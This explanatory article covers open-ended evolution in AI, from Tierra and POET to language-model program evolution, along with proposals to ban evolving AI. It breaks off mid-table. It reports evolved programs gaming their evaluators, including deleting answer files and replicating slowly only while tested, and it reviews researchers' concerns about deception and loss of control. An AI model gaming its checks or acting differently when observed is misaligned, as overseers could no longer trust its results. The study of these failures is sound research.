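# Open-ended evolution in AI research and proposals to ban it

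## How an evolutionary loop works and what an evolution ban would target

Open-ended evolution, in AI research, is the attempt to build computer processes that keep producing new and more complex results, much as life on Earth has done. These processes use an evolutionary loop, in which software copies something with changes, tests the copies, and picks some as parents of the next round. POET (2019) used such a loop to evolve obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that had to cross them. AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves computer programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) evolves a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

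Some scientists and legislators want limits on this work or something close to it. In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS that AI systems able to evolve may soon emerge. They want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of six listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Whether either kind of rule would cover POET or the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on what those loops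 copy and who or what does the selecting.

### One turn of the loop

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes HADA, a system with all the usual parts of an evolutionary loop. It is designed to evolve optimizers, which are programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. HADA starts from one deliberately naive optimizer, a folder of Python code. It trains and tests the optimizer, then stores the code in a tree with its score and logs.

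Each step of the loop starts when HADA draws one project from the tree to serve as the parent. Two agents then work on it, each a language model with instructions and access to files. The "hyper agent" reads the parent's record and rewrites both agents' instructions, including its own. The "task agent" then edits the optimizer's code. The evaluator, the test that scores each new variant, briefly trains the edited optimizer and runs it five times on a set of test problems. HADA adds the result to the tree as a child of the parent. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps.

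The tree is an archive, the stored collection from which new parents are chosen. The rule for choosing them is called parent selection. HADA's rule favors projects with high scores and few children so far. Every working project has some chance of selection, since a mediocre project may be one edit away from a good one, but projects that crash are never selected. The agents edit files, not the language model they run on. That model is a frozen model, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during the run.

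### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether a process like this counts as natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin and requires variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, restated Darwin's argument as three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another, those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith considers this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, though Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, proposes replacements. Lewontin's 1985 wording, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, applies heredity to traits in general: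 offspring resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

None of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection refers to genes or life. He stressed that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, and that resources need not be scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

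Lewontin also described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group on bare RNA molecules, which an enzyme copied, sometimes with errors. With a chemical inhibitor in the tube, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the experimenters added the inhibitor. In software, too, which variants spread in an evolutionary loop depends on the evaluator or whatever serves as one.

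If a company runs a thousand identical copies of one language model, it can start more of them, and some may multiply faster because they run on a better server. But every new copy is the same as the others, so no trait can become more common and no changes accumulate. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich describe most computer viruses the same way, since they spread at different rates without any source of variation. Self-replication, which several legislative proposals name as a danger, is therefore different from evolution, and a system can replicate for years without evolving.

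An archive of altered agents can meet all three conditions. Edits supply the variation. A child starts from its parent's code, so it inherits much of what the parent did well or badly. Parent selection gives some agents more children than others because of their scores. Not every archive meets these conditions, however. If the loop chose parents at random, regardless of score, differences in reproduction would be luck. If each edit were so drastic that a child's score had nothing to do with its parent's, fitness would not be heritable and the loop would be searching at random.

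Only some parts of HADA meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution. Its optimizers do, because they vary, inherit traits and leave unequal numbers of offspring. The two agents that do the editing modify themselves but don't evolve, at least in Lewontin's sense. In the published pseudocode, each step overwrites them, so only one version of each exists at any time and there are no others for it to compete with.

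### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose one variant leaves 1.1 copies for every 1.0 that its rival leaves, and that it starts as 1% of the population. The quantity to follow is the ratio of the variant to its rival, which begins at 1 to 99. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1. The two are level when the ratio reaches 1, so the number of generations *n* satisfies

1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

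The variant spreads slowly at first, reaching about 3% after 12 generations and 9% after 24, then half at 48 and 91% at 72. A variant with a larger advantage spreads much faster. Lewontin cites a case in evening primroses where one type of pollen beats another by 2.7 to 1. At that rate, a variant goes from 1% to half in fewer than five generations.

The formula counts generations, regardless of how long each one lasts. Forty-eight generations take 1,200 years for humans, at 25 years each, but two days for a software loop that completes one every hour. However, a rare variant with a small edge will often die out by chance before it multiplies. An archive that deletes nothing also follows the formula only loosely, because old variants stay available and the parent-selection rule may be designed to select them again.

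### Open-endedness

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and more complex results without a fixed end point. Much evolutionary software is not open-ended. For example, an engineer who evolves a bridge design for the lowest weight has fixed the target in advance, and the run ends when the weight stops falling. An open-ended run has no single number to minimize, and it succeeds as long as it keeps producing surprising and worthwhile results.

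"Worthwhile surprises" is vague, and a group at Google DeepMind tried to make it exact. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine a system that puts out a sequence of artifacts (designs, programs, game strategies) and an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The definition has two parts:

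- The system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any time t, a harder artifact always lies further ahead: for every T > t there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E is the average over chance.
- The system is learnable if a longer history always helps: for t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is open-ended for that observer when both conditions hold. Two imaginary televisions show why both are needed and why random change alone is not enough. One displays random static. The observer soon learns the statistics of static, and after that nothing on the screen is new, even though each dot remains unpredictable. The other occasionally switches to a random new channel. It keeps surprising the observer, but earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so watching longer does not help the observer predict it.

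Researchers have a practical reason for giving up the fixed target. In POET, agents moved between obstacle courses during the run, and some eventually solved courses that could not be solved by training on them directly. These agents had learned the skills they needed on other courses, which a score that measured only progress on the final course would not have rewarded.

Optimization and open-endedness can overlap, because a fixed objective can produce open-ended results when the opponent keeps improving. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended, even though every version had the same aim of winning at Go. AlphaGo trained against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and it kept producing strategies that were new to human experts and that they could learn from.

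The definition also depends on who is watching and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an alien who knows far more about aerospace. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, produced new abilities for about a month before the novelty leveled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended. They expect POET to stop producing new abilities too, once its agents can handle every terrain it can represent. A rule against systems with "no fixed end point" would have to specify whether it covers systems whose designers set no end point or systems that never reach one. Under the second meaning, the rule would not cover AdA, or POET if it levels off as expected.

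Open-endedness and evolution are also separate properties. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley's 2014 definition of open-endedness applied only to evolving populations, in which individuals had to meet a minimal criterion to reproduce and evolution had to keep creating new ways of meeting it. Hughes and colleagues later dropped the requirement that anything reproduce. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) starts from nearly the same formal definition as Hughes and colleagues, but applies the term "open-ended AI" to a continuum that includes language models with added memory. A ban on "open-ended AI" in that broad sense would cover products that do not evolve in the biological sense.

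### What the ban would cover

An "evolution ban" is a possible rule that would forbid AI systems that reproduce with heritable variation and selection and have no fixed end point. As of early December 2026, no law or bill appears to use evolution as its criterion. The closest proposals are based on capability, which Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses to define superintelligence, or on behavior such as self-replication, which Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* addresses.

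The clause about end points keeps the rule from forbidding the bridge engineer's software, along with decades of ordinary evolutionary optimization, and the clause about reproduction keeps it from covering AlphaGo. How the rule would treat a particular loop still depends on what the loop copies, who sets the selection rule, whether the loop can change itself, and where the copies can run.

A loop may copy environments, programs, agent code or model weights. An environment such as an obstacle course is not an AI system on any ordinary reading, and neither is a program such as an evolved sorting routine, even if a language model wrote all of it. Agent code is harder to classify. It consists of the prompts, tools and program around a foundation model (a large general-purpose trained model). Two agents with different code may share the same frozen model, so a lawyer could argue that no AI system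 has reproduced. That argument fails when a loop copies altered weights, because the result is a new model. HADA falls between these cases because its offspring are programs, but each contains a small neural network that HADA trains during the test.

HADA selects using a score that Yu and colleagues chose. In other systems, the selection rule could be a benchmark, the preferences of paying customers, or survival alone. In an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use "breeder" for scenarios in which humans impose the selection criteria and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The evolution ban as worded covers both, because Lewontin's conditions hold for dog breeding as well as for the natural evolution of wolves. Exempting breeder scenarios would require an explicit exception.

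Some loops change only what they produce, never their own machinery. Others can edit parts of themselves, and here the evolution ban overlaps with proposals against recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, including its own ability to make further improvements. Yu and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes to an agent based on test results, whereas an older theoretical design required a mathematical proof, and that a later system called Hyperagents also allows the procedure for making changes to be edited. HADA's project files include the testing procedure, so a loop built this way needs a separate lock on the evaluator for its scores to be meaningful.

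Location is the easiest of the four to overlook because Lewontin's conditions don't include it. HADA's optimizers work on synthetic mathematical problems, and when the run ends they are files in a folder. An agent with a browser, a cloud account and money for computing time can act on the internet, even if the loop that produced it is identical. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, see the ability to replicate with heritable variation as what makes the ecosystem scenario possible. A ban that ignored location would treat a loop in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment that limits what running code can reach) the same as one with unrestricted internet access.

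Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a checklist that covers most of this. They object that many current governance frameworks look at a model's capability and intended use but do not identify the point at which a system becomes a population of persistent, modifiable agents. Assessors would look for autonomous copying, lasting inheritance of things like prompts and code, a mechanism for variation, a selection pressure, and access to outside environments. The selection pressures they list range from benchmarks to evasion, so a laboratory loop that can start its own copies and use a command line might show all five properties while its researchers stay fully in charge. The thresholds they attach, which include sandboxed execution and a bar on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves, distinguish such a loop from an uncontrolled one.

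## From digital organisms to POET, 1990 to 2020

### Programs that competed for processor time

In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which programs evolved without being scored. Each organism was a short machine-code program that copied itself into free memory. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* compares Tierra's processor time to energy and its memory to space. Ray wrote the first organism by hand. The copying was deliberately unreliable, so offspring sometimes differed from their parents. The system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors, and programs that copied themselves quickly left more descendants. Tierra therefore met all three of Lewontin's conditions without an evaluator.

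In an earlier virtual world by Steen Rasmussen, programs kept overwriting their neighbors as they copied themselves, and the populations soon died out, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. Ray chose a more error-tolerant set of instructions for Tierra. A complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened.

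The ecology, which Ray had not planned, arose from the way Tierra's programs located their own subroutines. A program searched memory for a matching pattern of code instead of jumping to a numbered address, and sometimes the match lay in a neighboring program. Some mutants had lost their copying code but could run a neighbor's. These parasites spread because they were shorter than their hosts and took less processor time to copy. Hosts whose patterns no longer matched were immune until new parasites appeared that got around the immunity. Later, "hyper-parasites" appeared that captured the processor time of parasites and used it to copy themselves.

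Even the first replicator can arise without a designer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how John Koza found self-replicating programs by random search, and how others emerged in later work from short programs that modified one another.

Tierra inspired Avida, which began at Caltech in 1993 and became the most widely used platform of its kind. Avida's programs also copy themselves, but those that perform calculations chosen by the researchers run faster and so replicate faster. Competition among the programs determines what else selection favors.

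Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex traits evolve. The hardest calculation in the experiment, called EQU, tests whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. It evolved in about half of the populations, each time in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Several of the lineages that reached it had first passed through harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half. A later mutation could then complete EQU in the damaged program. A search that kept only the current best program would have deleted these damaged ancestors.

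### High scores for the wrong thing

Most evolutionary software has an evaluator, and programs often score well without doing what the researcher wanted. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand stories of surprises, received 90 submissions and published 32. They picked the best stories, so the collection doesn't measure how often surprises happen, but they suspect that a mismatch between the score and the researcher's intention is the most common surprise in the field.

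In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement. The early winners were tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel farther. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

The program-repair system GenProg scores a candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. The programs were able to change these files, and one evolved program deleted them. The evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and its peers.

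In Avida, Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms withstand frequent mutations, and for that he needed to stop them from replicating faster. The system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while, then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received them. This could happen without any planning by the organisms, because the only fast mutants that survived to leave descendants were those that replicated slowly during the test.

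Ofria next used the same random inputs in the test as in the ordinary environment. That helped, but organisms that performed the speed-boosting calculations only half the time still had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

### Why keep a worse solution?

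Even a well-chosen score can mislead a search, and researchers call such a score deceptive. Suppose a robot in a maze earns points for ending close to the exit, and only a wall separates the exit from a dead end. Robots that enter the dead end score well, and every route out of it lowers their score at first. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, makes a similar point about the microwave oven, which came from radar technology and would never have been invented by paying engineers to heat food ever faster.

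Kenneth Stanley reached the same idea by accident while using Picbreeder, a platform he had helped build on which people evolve pictures by choosing which ones to breed. He was breeding variants of an alien face when the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and soon he had a picture of a car. This led him to conceive novelty search, which he and Joel Lehman then formalized.

Novelty search ignores the goal and selects whatever behaves most differently from what came before. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) defines the novelty of a behavior *x* as its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbors, which can include an archive of past behaviors:

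ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are those neighbors. In the maze experiments, the distance between two robots was simply the distance between the points where they ended up, as *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) explains. Once several robots have ended in the dead end, another one that stops there earns almost nothing. A robot that reaches an unvisited corner becomes a parent even if the corner is far from the exit. In this way novelty search solved mazes that defeated a search for the exit.

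The researcher still has to decide which differences count. Clune points out that a neural network's weights can be set in almost endless ways that make a robot fall over immediately, and that this variety is useless. Novelty search also makes little progress when the space of possible behaviors has no limits, because it can keep finding new behaviors that don't lead to anything useful.

Quality-diversity algorithms address this by selecting for both variety and performance. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into a grid. Each cell stores the best robot found so far with those features, called the elite. The algorithm makes a modified copy of an elite, tests it, and works out which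 cell it belongs in. The copy takes that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the current elite. If performance is measured by speed, a slow, tall, heavy robot stays in the grid until the algorithm finds a faster one of similar height and weight, however fast the small robots are.

A changed copy may also belong in a different cell from its parent and beat the elite there. Clune calls this goal switching. It lets an improvement from one part of the grid restart progress in another part where it has stopped.

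The archive that MAP-Elites builds can help a robot recover from damage. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in simulation to find a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. It even found a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground, with the robot flipped onto its back and walking on its elbows. The researchers had assumed that cell would stay empty. A search for the single fastest gait would have discarded nearly all of these gaits. When the researchers damaged the real robot, it could use the stored gaits to find, in under two minutes, one that still worked.

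Keeping so many solutions takes a large number of evaluations, and *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) proposes a version of MAP-Elites that needs fewer. It is also unsettled whether searching for variety makes the resulting networks easier to adapt. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search produced more compact networks, and that changing them gave more varied behavior, but Clune's group found that such networks were no faster at adapting to new tasks.

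### AI-generating algorithms

Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, thought that methods like these might lead to general AI, by which he roughly meant AI as smart as humans or smarter. Most researchers, he argued, were following a "manual" path. They were discovering the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, on the assumption that somebody would later fit dozens or hundreds of them together. Clune proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, that would start simple and learn as much as possible by itself. The proposal has three pillars:

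- **Meta-learning architectures.** An algorithm searches for the structure of the neural network, such as how its parts connect, so that people do not have to design it.
- **Meta-learning the learning algorithms.** An outer process trains a network on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In one version the network's weights stay fixed while it works on a task, and the learning happens in its changing internal activity.
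- **Generating effective learning environments.** The algorithm creates the tasks themselves, along with their rewards and a suitable order.

Clune had two main arguments. First, researchers in computer vision had spent decades designing features by hand, and from about 2012 systems that learned the features did better. He expected the design of AI itself to follow the same pattern. Second, natural evolution had already produced general intelligence from a simple process, so the approach could work. Evolution had used an unfathomable amount of computation, but Clune was betting that researchers could work out which parts of evolution mattered and avoid most of that computation. He thought an AI-GA was more likely than the manual path to produce general intelligence first, but with "high uncertainty".

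The third pillar was the least developed. Programs that play against themselves face ever stronger opponents, but the world around them stays the same, so self-play at Go cannot teach a program to drive. Clune wanted the environments to change too. They could be generated with a target task in mind, but for a goal as ambitious as general AI, he preferred an open-ended process that keeps generating new challenges and solutions to them.

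Clune objected when people called AI-GAs an "evolutionary approach", because the outer process could also use gradient methods, which calculate how to adjust a network's weights instead of copying and selecting. He also feared that colleagues who had written off evolutionary methods would dismiss the idea without reading about it. An AI-GA need not be open-ended either, since it could aim to pass the Turing test and stop when it succeeded. A rule that defined its target by reproduction and the lack of an end point could therefore fail to cover some AI-GAs.

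### How POET works

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) took a first step on the third pillar. Its agents are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulation. A small neural network controls each walker's hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or wasting effort, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. Each course is described by a short list of numbers that give the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps, the height and number of the stairs, and the roughness of the ground.

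A run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker. POET then repeats four operations, some of them only at intervals:

1. **Mutation.** A course can have offspring once its walker scores at least 200 on it. POET copies such courses and randomly changes some of their numbers, for example by making stumps 0.2 units higher or lower. It generates 512 candidates at a time.
2. **Filtering.** A new course must give its starting walker a score between 50 and 300. Below 50 the course is too hard to learn from, and above 300 it is too easy to teach anything. Among those that pass, the more novel courses have priority. The main experiments kept 20 courses active, and the oldest made way for new ones.
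3. **Optimization.** Each walker trains on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** POET tries each walker on the other active courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The training in the third operation uses a method called evolution strategies. Write θ for the walker's weights. The method makes 512 noisy copies, where copy *i* has weights θ + σεᵢ, εᵢ is random noise and σ sets its size. It measures each copy's score Eᵢ and then updates the weights:

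θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Eᵢεᵢ,

where *n* is 512 and α sets the size of the step. The weights move toward the changes that scored well, and the method discards the copies. Despite its name, this operation works much like ordinary training, with one network that gradually improves.

Both the courses and the walkers in POET evolve in Lewontin's sense. The courses vary, pass on their features and leave different numbers of offspring. The walkers do too, because POET copies a successful network's trained weights to other courses, where the network keeps changing.

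An example from Wang and colleagues shows why transfer matters. On flat ground, a walker learned to shuffle along on its knees, and nothing there rewarded it for learning to stand. At iteration 400, POET made a version of the course with small stumps, and a copy of the kneeling walker started training on it. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, it transferred back to the flat course and replaced the kneeling walker. After 3,000 iterations, the upright walker scored 349. When the researchers trained the kneeling walker for as long without transfer, it never stood up and scored only 309.

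### POET against direct training

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, using the same optimizer. Each course got five training runs of up to 16,000 steps. Success required a score of 230, but the best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on very large steps and 19.2 on a mix of obstacles. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

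A fairer comparison is with a curriculum, in which a walker starts on flat ground and the obstacles gradually grow to match the target course. Wang and colleagues built one that made the course harder whenever the walker scored 200. They grouped target courses by how many of three thresholds each one met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5. The standard benchmark used 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. Walkers trained with the curriculum often solved courses that met one threshold, but they failed on those that met two or three.

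Both comparisons favor POET in one respect, because the researchers chose the test courses from those that POET had already solved. POET is not guaranteed to solve a course chosen in advance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The computing budgets also differed, because the curriculum got only as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target. That count excluded POET's work on other branches, any of which might have supplied a useful walker. A full POET run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores.

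The test without transfer avoids these problems because it compares POET with a version of itself. In the three normal runs, about half of some 19,000 replacement attempts per run succeeded. When the researchers repeated the runs without transfer, POET solved no course that passed all three thresholds. This result is the experiment's best evidence that stepping stones from other courses mattered, at least in a simple walking simulation.

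### Enhanced POET and later work

The original POET could not generate new kinds of courses indefinitely. Its courses had a maximum gap width and stump height, and it measured novelty by comparing the same hand-picked numbers that described the courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) made four changes to the algorithm.

The most important was a measure of novelty that needs no knowledge of obstacle courses. POET runs all current and archived walkers on each course, caps extreme scores and ranks the walkers. Two courses count as different if the walkers rank differently on them. For example, a walker that holds one leg up wastes energy and may come last on flat ground, but may come first on a course with stumps to step over. The measure can therefore identify stumps as a new kind of challenge without a definition of a stump. In principle, it would also work for mazes or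 mathematics problems.

Wang and colleagues also made transfer stricter and reduced the computation it needs. A visiting walker now has to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a step of training, and POET skips the training if the visitor fails the first test. A small neural network replaced the short list of numbers that defined the terrain, allowing much more varied shapes. They also added a general measure of whether a run is still producing innovations. Wang and colleagues called the result the most open-ended demonstration by an algorithm to date. The walkers' bodies and the laws of their simulated world were still fixed.

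Later researchers kept the archive and the stepping stones but changed what evolves. Yu and colleagues trace a line from artificial life to Evolution through Large Models, in which a language model makes the mutations, and then to the Darwin Gödel Machine. HADA's rule for choosing parents comes from that line of work. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) brings these ideas back toward biology, using novelty search as a model of adaptation in which organisms need only be good enough and evolution does more than maximize fitness.

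### Risks the researchers saw

Clune urged people to do more AI-GA research, but in the same paper described it as more dangerous than the manual path. An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence greater than our own. Someone might combine the right ingredients without knowing it and start that process overnight. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

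He also worried about the values that might emerge. A researcher who copies nature's competition might get violence and deception along with intelligence, because they help an agent survive. Some people would have a reason to use fierce competition if it were, or seemed to be, the fastest route to general AI. Ofria's organisms are a small example of how selection can favor hiding an ability without anyone intending it.

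Clune expected an AI-GA's products to be harder to understand than a machine that people had built piece by piece. He conceded that this might not matter much, since existing neural networks were already so opaque. His last concern was that simulated evolution might cause enormous suffering if its agents could feel, just as natural evolution had on the way to human intelligence. He asked whether society should ban research into algorithms that create such suffering, and left the question open.

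He published against the advice of people he respected. He believed that technology does more good than harm and that society was better off knowing about this path. He also doubted that people would leave it unexplored if it was the fastest. That last argument assumes that a ban would fail, which supporters of a ban would dispute.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) examine why such a process is hard to steer. They distinguish between what the designer wants (the ideal objective), what the algorithm rewards (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). In ordinary machine learning the first two are usually close, because someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. But a designer of an open-ended search who wants intelligence may reward only survival and reproduction, hoping that intelligence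 will emerge. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone regulating an economy.

The agents can then drift away from the incentives that produced them. Human hunger evolved because it kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. AI safety researchers usually treat such drift as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people also use birth control, make art and care about justice, none of which maximizes reproduction, and they suggest that nearly everything of moral worth comes from this freedom. A designer who wants creative agents may therefore hesitate to tie them tightly to a fixed goal, though the example does not show that artificial agents would use the same freedom well.

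The evidence they found on control is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia caused severe ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The foxes fit what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry later called the breeder scenario, while the toads show how quickly control can fail once animals live and breed in the wild.

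Ecoffet and colleagues offered "few confident recommendations" and proposed experiments instead. One is to stop an open-ended run partway, continue it several times with different random numbers, and measure how far the results diverge. Another is to have novelty search find as many behaviors as possible without testing any that crash into a wall. A third would move POET's walkers into a simulation with slightly different physics, as a stand-in for the real world, where running an open-ended search was too expensive to be practical in 2020. Because of that expense, they expected many of the near-term risks to come from agents that trained in simulation and then failed in reality.

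Four years later, Hughes and colleagues still described the leading open-ended systems as confined to narrow simulations, and warned that the danger grows when such systems act directly on the world. They hoped existing methods for safe exploration would also work for these systems. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* is less optimistic about control, because a constraint that works early in a run may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep revising it.

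## Language models that evolve programs, 2022 to 2026

### From random edits to plausible ones

POET made new courses by changing numbers at random, and small changes, such as enlarging a stump by 0.2 units, produced similar courses. In program code, a small random change often stops the program from running or makes it do something unrelated. Researchers in genetic programming, the field concerned with evolving programs, usually dealt with this by choosing in advance which functions and variables evolution could use. That made useful mutations more likely but limited what could evolve.

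*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced ELM, a method that uses a language model to mutate programs. The model was trained on diffs, the records of edits that programmers store on sites such as GitHub. Each diff comes with a short message about its purpose, and the model learned to predict the edit from the original file and the message. ELM gives the model a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", then applies the edit the model generates.

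The researchers first tested the idea on a short program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, of which four were misnamed variables and the fifth changed the two to a three. A single mutation had to fix every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. The diff model could fix all five, and its success rate dropped only with the fifth bug, which was a different kind of mistake.

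Much of the gap arises because random edits correct each bug independently. If a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of correcting each bug, it has a 1 in 10 billion chance of correcting five at once. The diff model's corrections are not independent, since an edit that restores one variable name will probably restore the others too.

The main experiment evolved Python programs that describe two-dimensional robots made of weights and oscillating springs. ELM sorted the robots by height, width and mass into a MAP-Elites grid of 1,728 cells. Each run started from one hand-written robot that could barely move and tested about a million edits. Most runs filled nearly the whole grid, although the model had seen no programs of this kind in training. Runs that started from a simple square were slower. They reached the cells for heavy robots only after the program acquired loops, or functions that worked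 together, to join many squares.

Even with better edits, robots from one starting design scored well through chaotic movements that seemed to work only on flat ground, where ELM tested them. Lehman and colleagues left those robots out of the later stages.

They also trained the mutation model further on the edits that the grid had accepted in a first set of runs. The retrained model produced more edits that ran, filled more cells and found better robots, though preliminary tests of further rounds showed diminishing returns. They then trained other language models on the evolved programs, up to 280,000 of them, and these models learned to write programs for new robots. A last stage of training taught these models to design a robot for a given terrain. This stage was unstable and some runs failed, but most of the resulting models designed robots that did at least as well as the best one in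 a large sample from the earlier stages.

Lehman and colleagues hoped that this would help with open-endedness. Enhanced POET and similar systems eventually slow down and stop because their worlds offer a limited number of possibilities. Human inventions keep changing the world that later inventors work in. For example, doors create a use for keys, and keys create a use for lock picks. Since a program can describe almost any artifact, agents that write programs might keep extending their own environment in the same way. The robot experiment was a first step toward such agents, but it did not put agents in a shared world.

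### FunSearch

Google DeepMind applied the method to unsolved problems. In *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), a person writes an evaluator and a simple starting program. FunSearch then repeatedly shows a language model some of the best programs so far and prompts it to write a better one. It runs and scores each new program and adds the best to the pool. Language models often make convincing mistakes, but faulty programs crash or get low scores, so they are rarely used in later prompts.

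FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In the card game Set, which Scientific American credits with inspiring problems of this sort, a small version of the problem is to deal out as many cards as possible without creating a valid trio. In some settings FunSearch found the largest cap sets known, the biggest improvement in 20 years. It also found rules for packing items into bins that used fewer bins than established rules of thumb.

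FunSearch's answer to the cap set problem was a short program that builds the set, and mathematicians learned more from it than they would have from a list of points. The researchers noticed symmetries in some high-scoring programs, used them to restate the problem, and got better results from the next run. People therefore contributed to the search, though they wrote none of the winning code.

### AlphaEvolve's cycle

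FunSearch could evolve only one short function at a time. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, and compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialized chips at once |
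| Samples needed from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Leading models, with better results from better models |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results and background material |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

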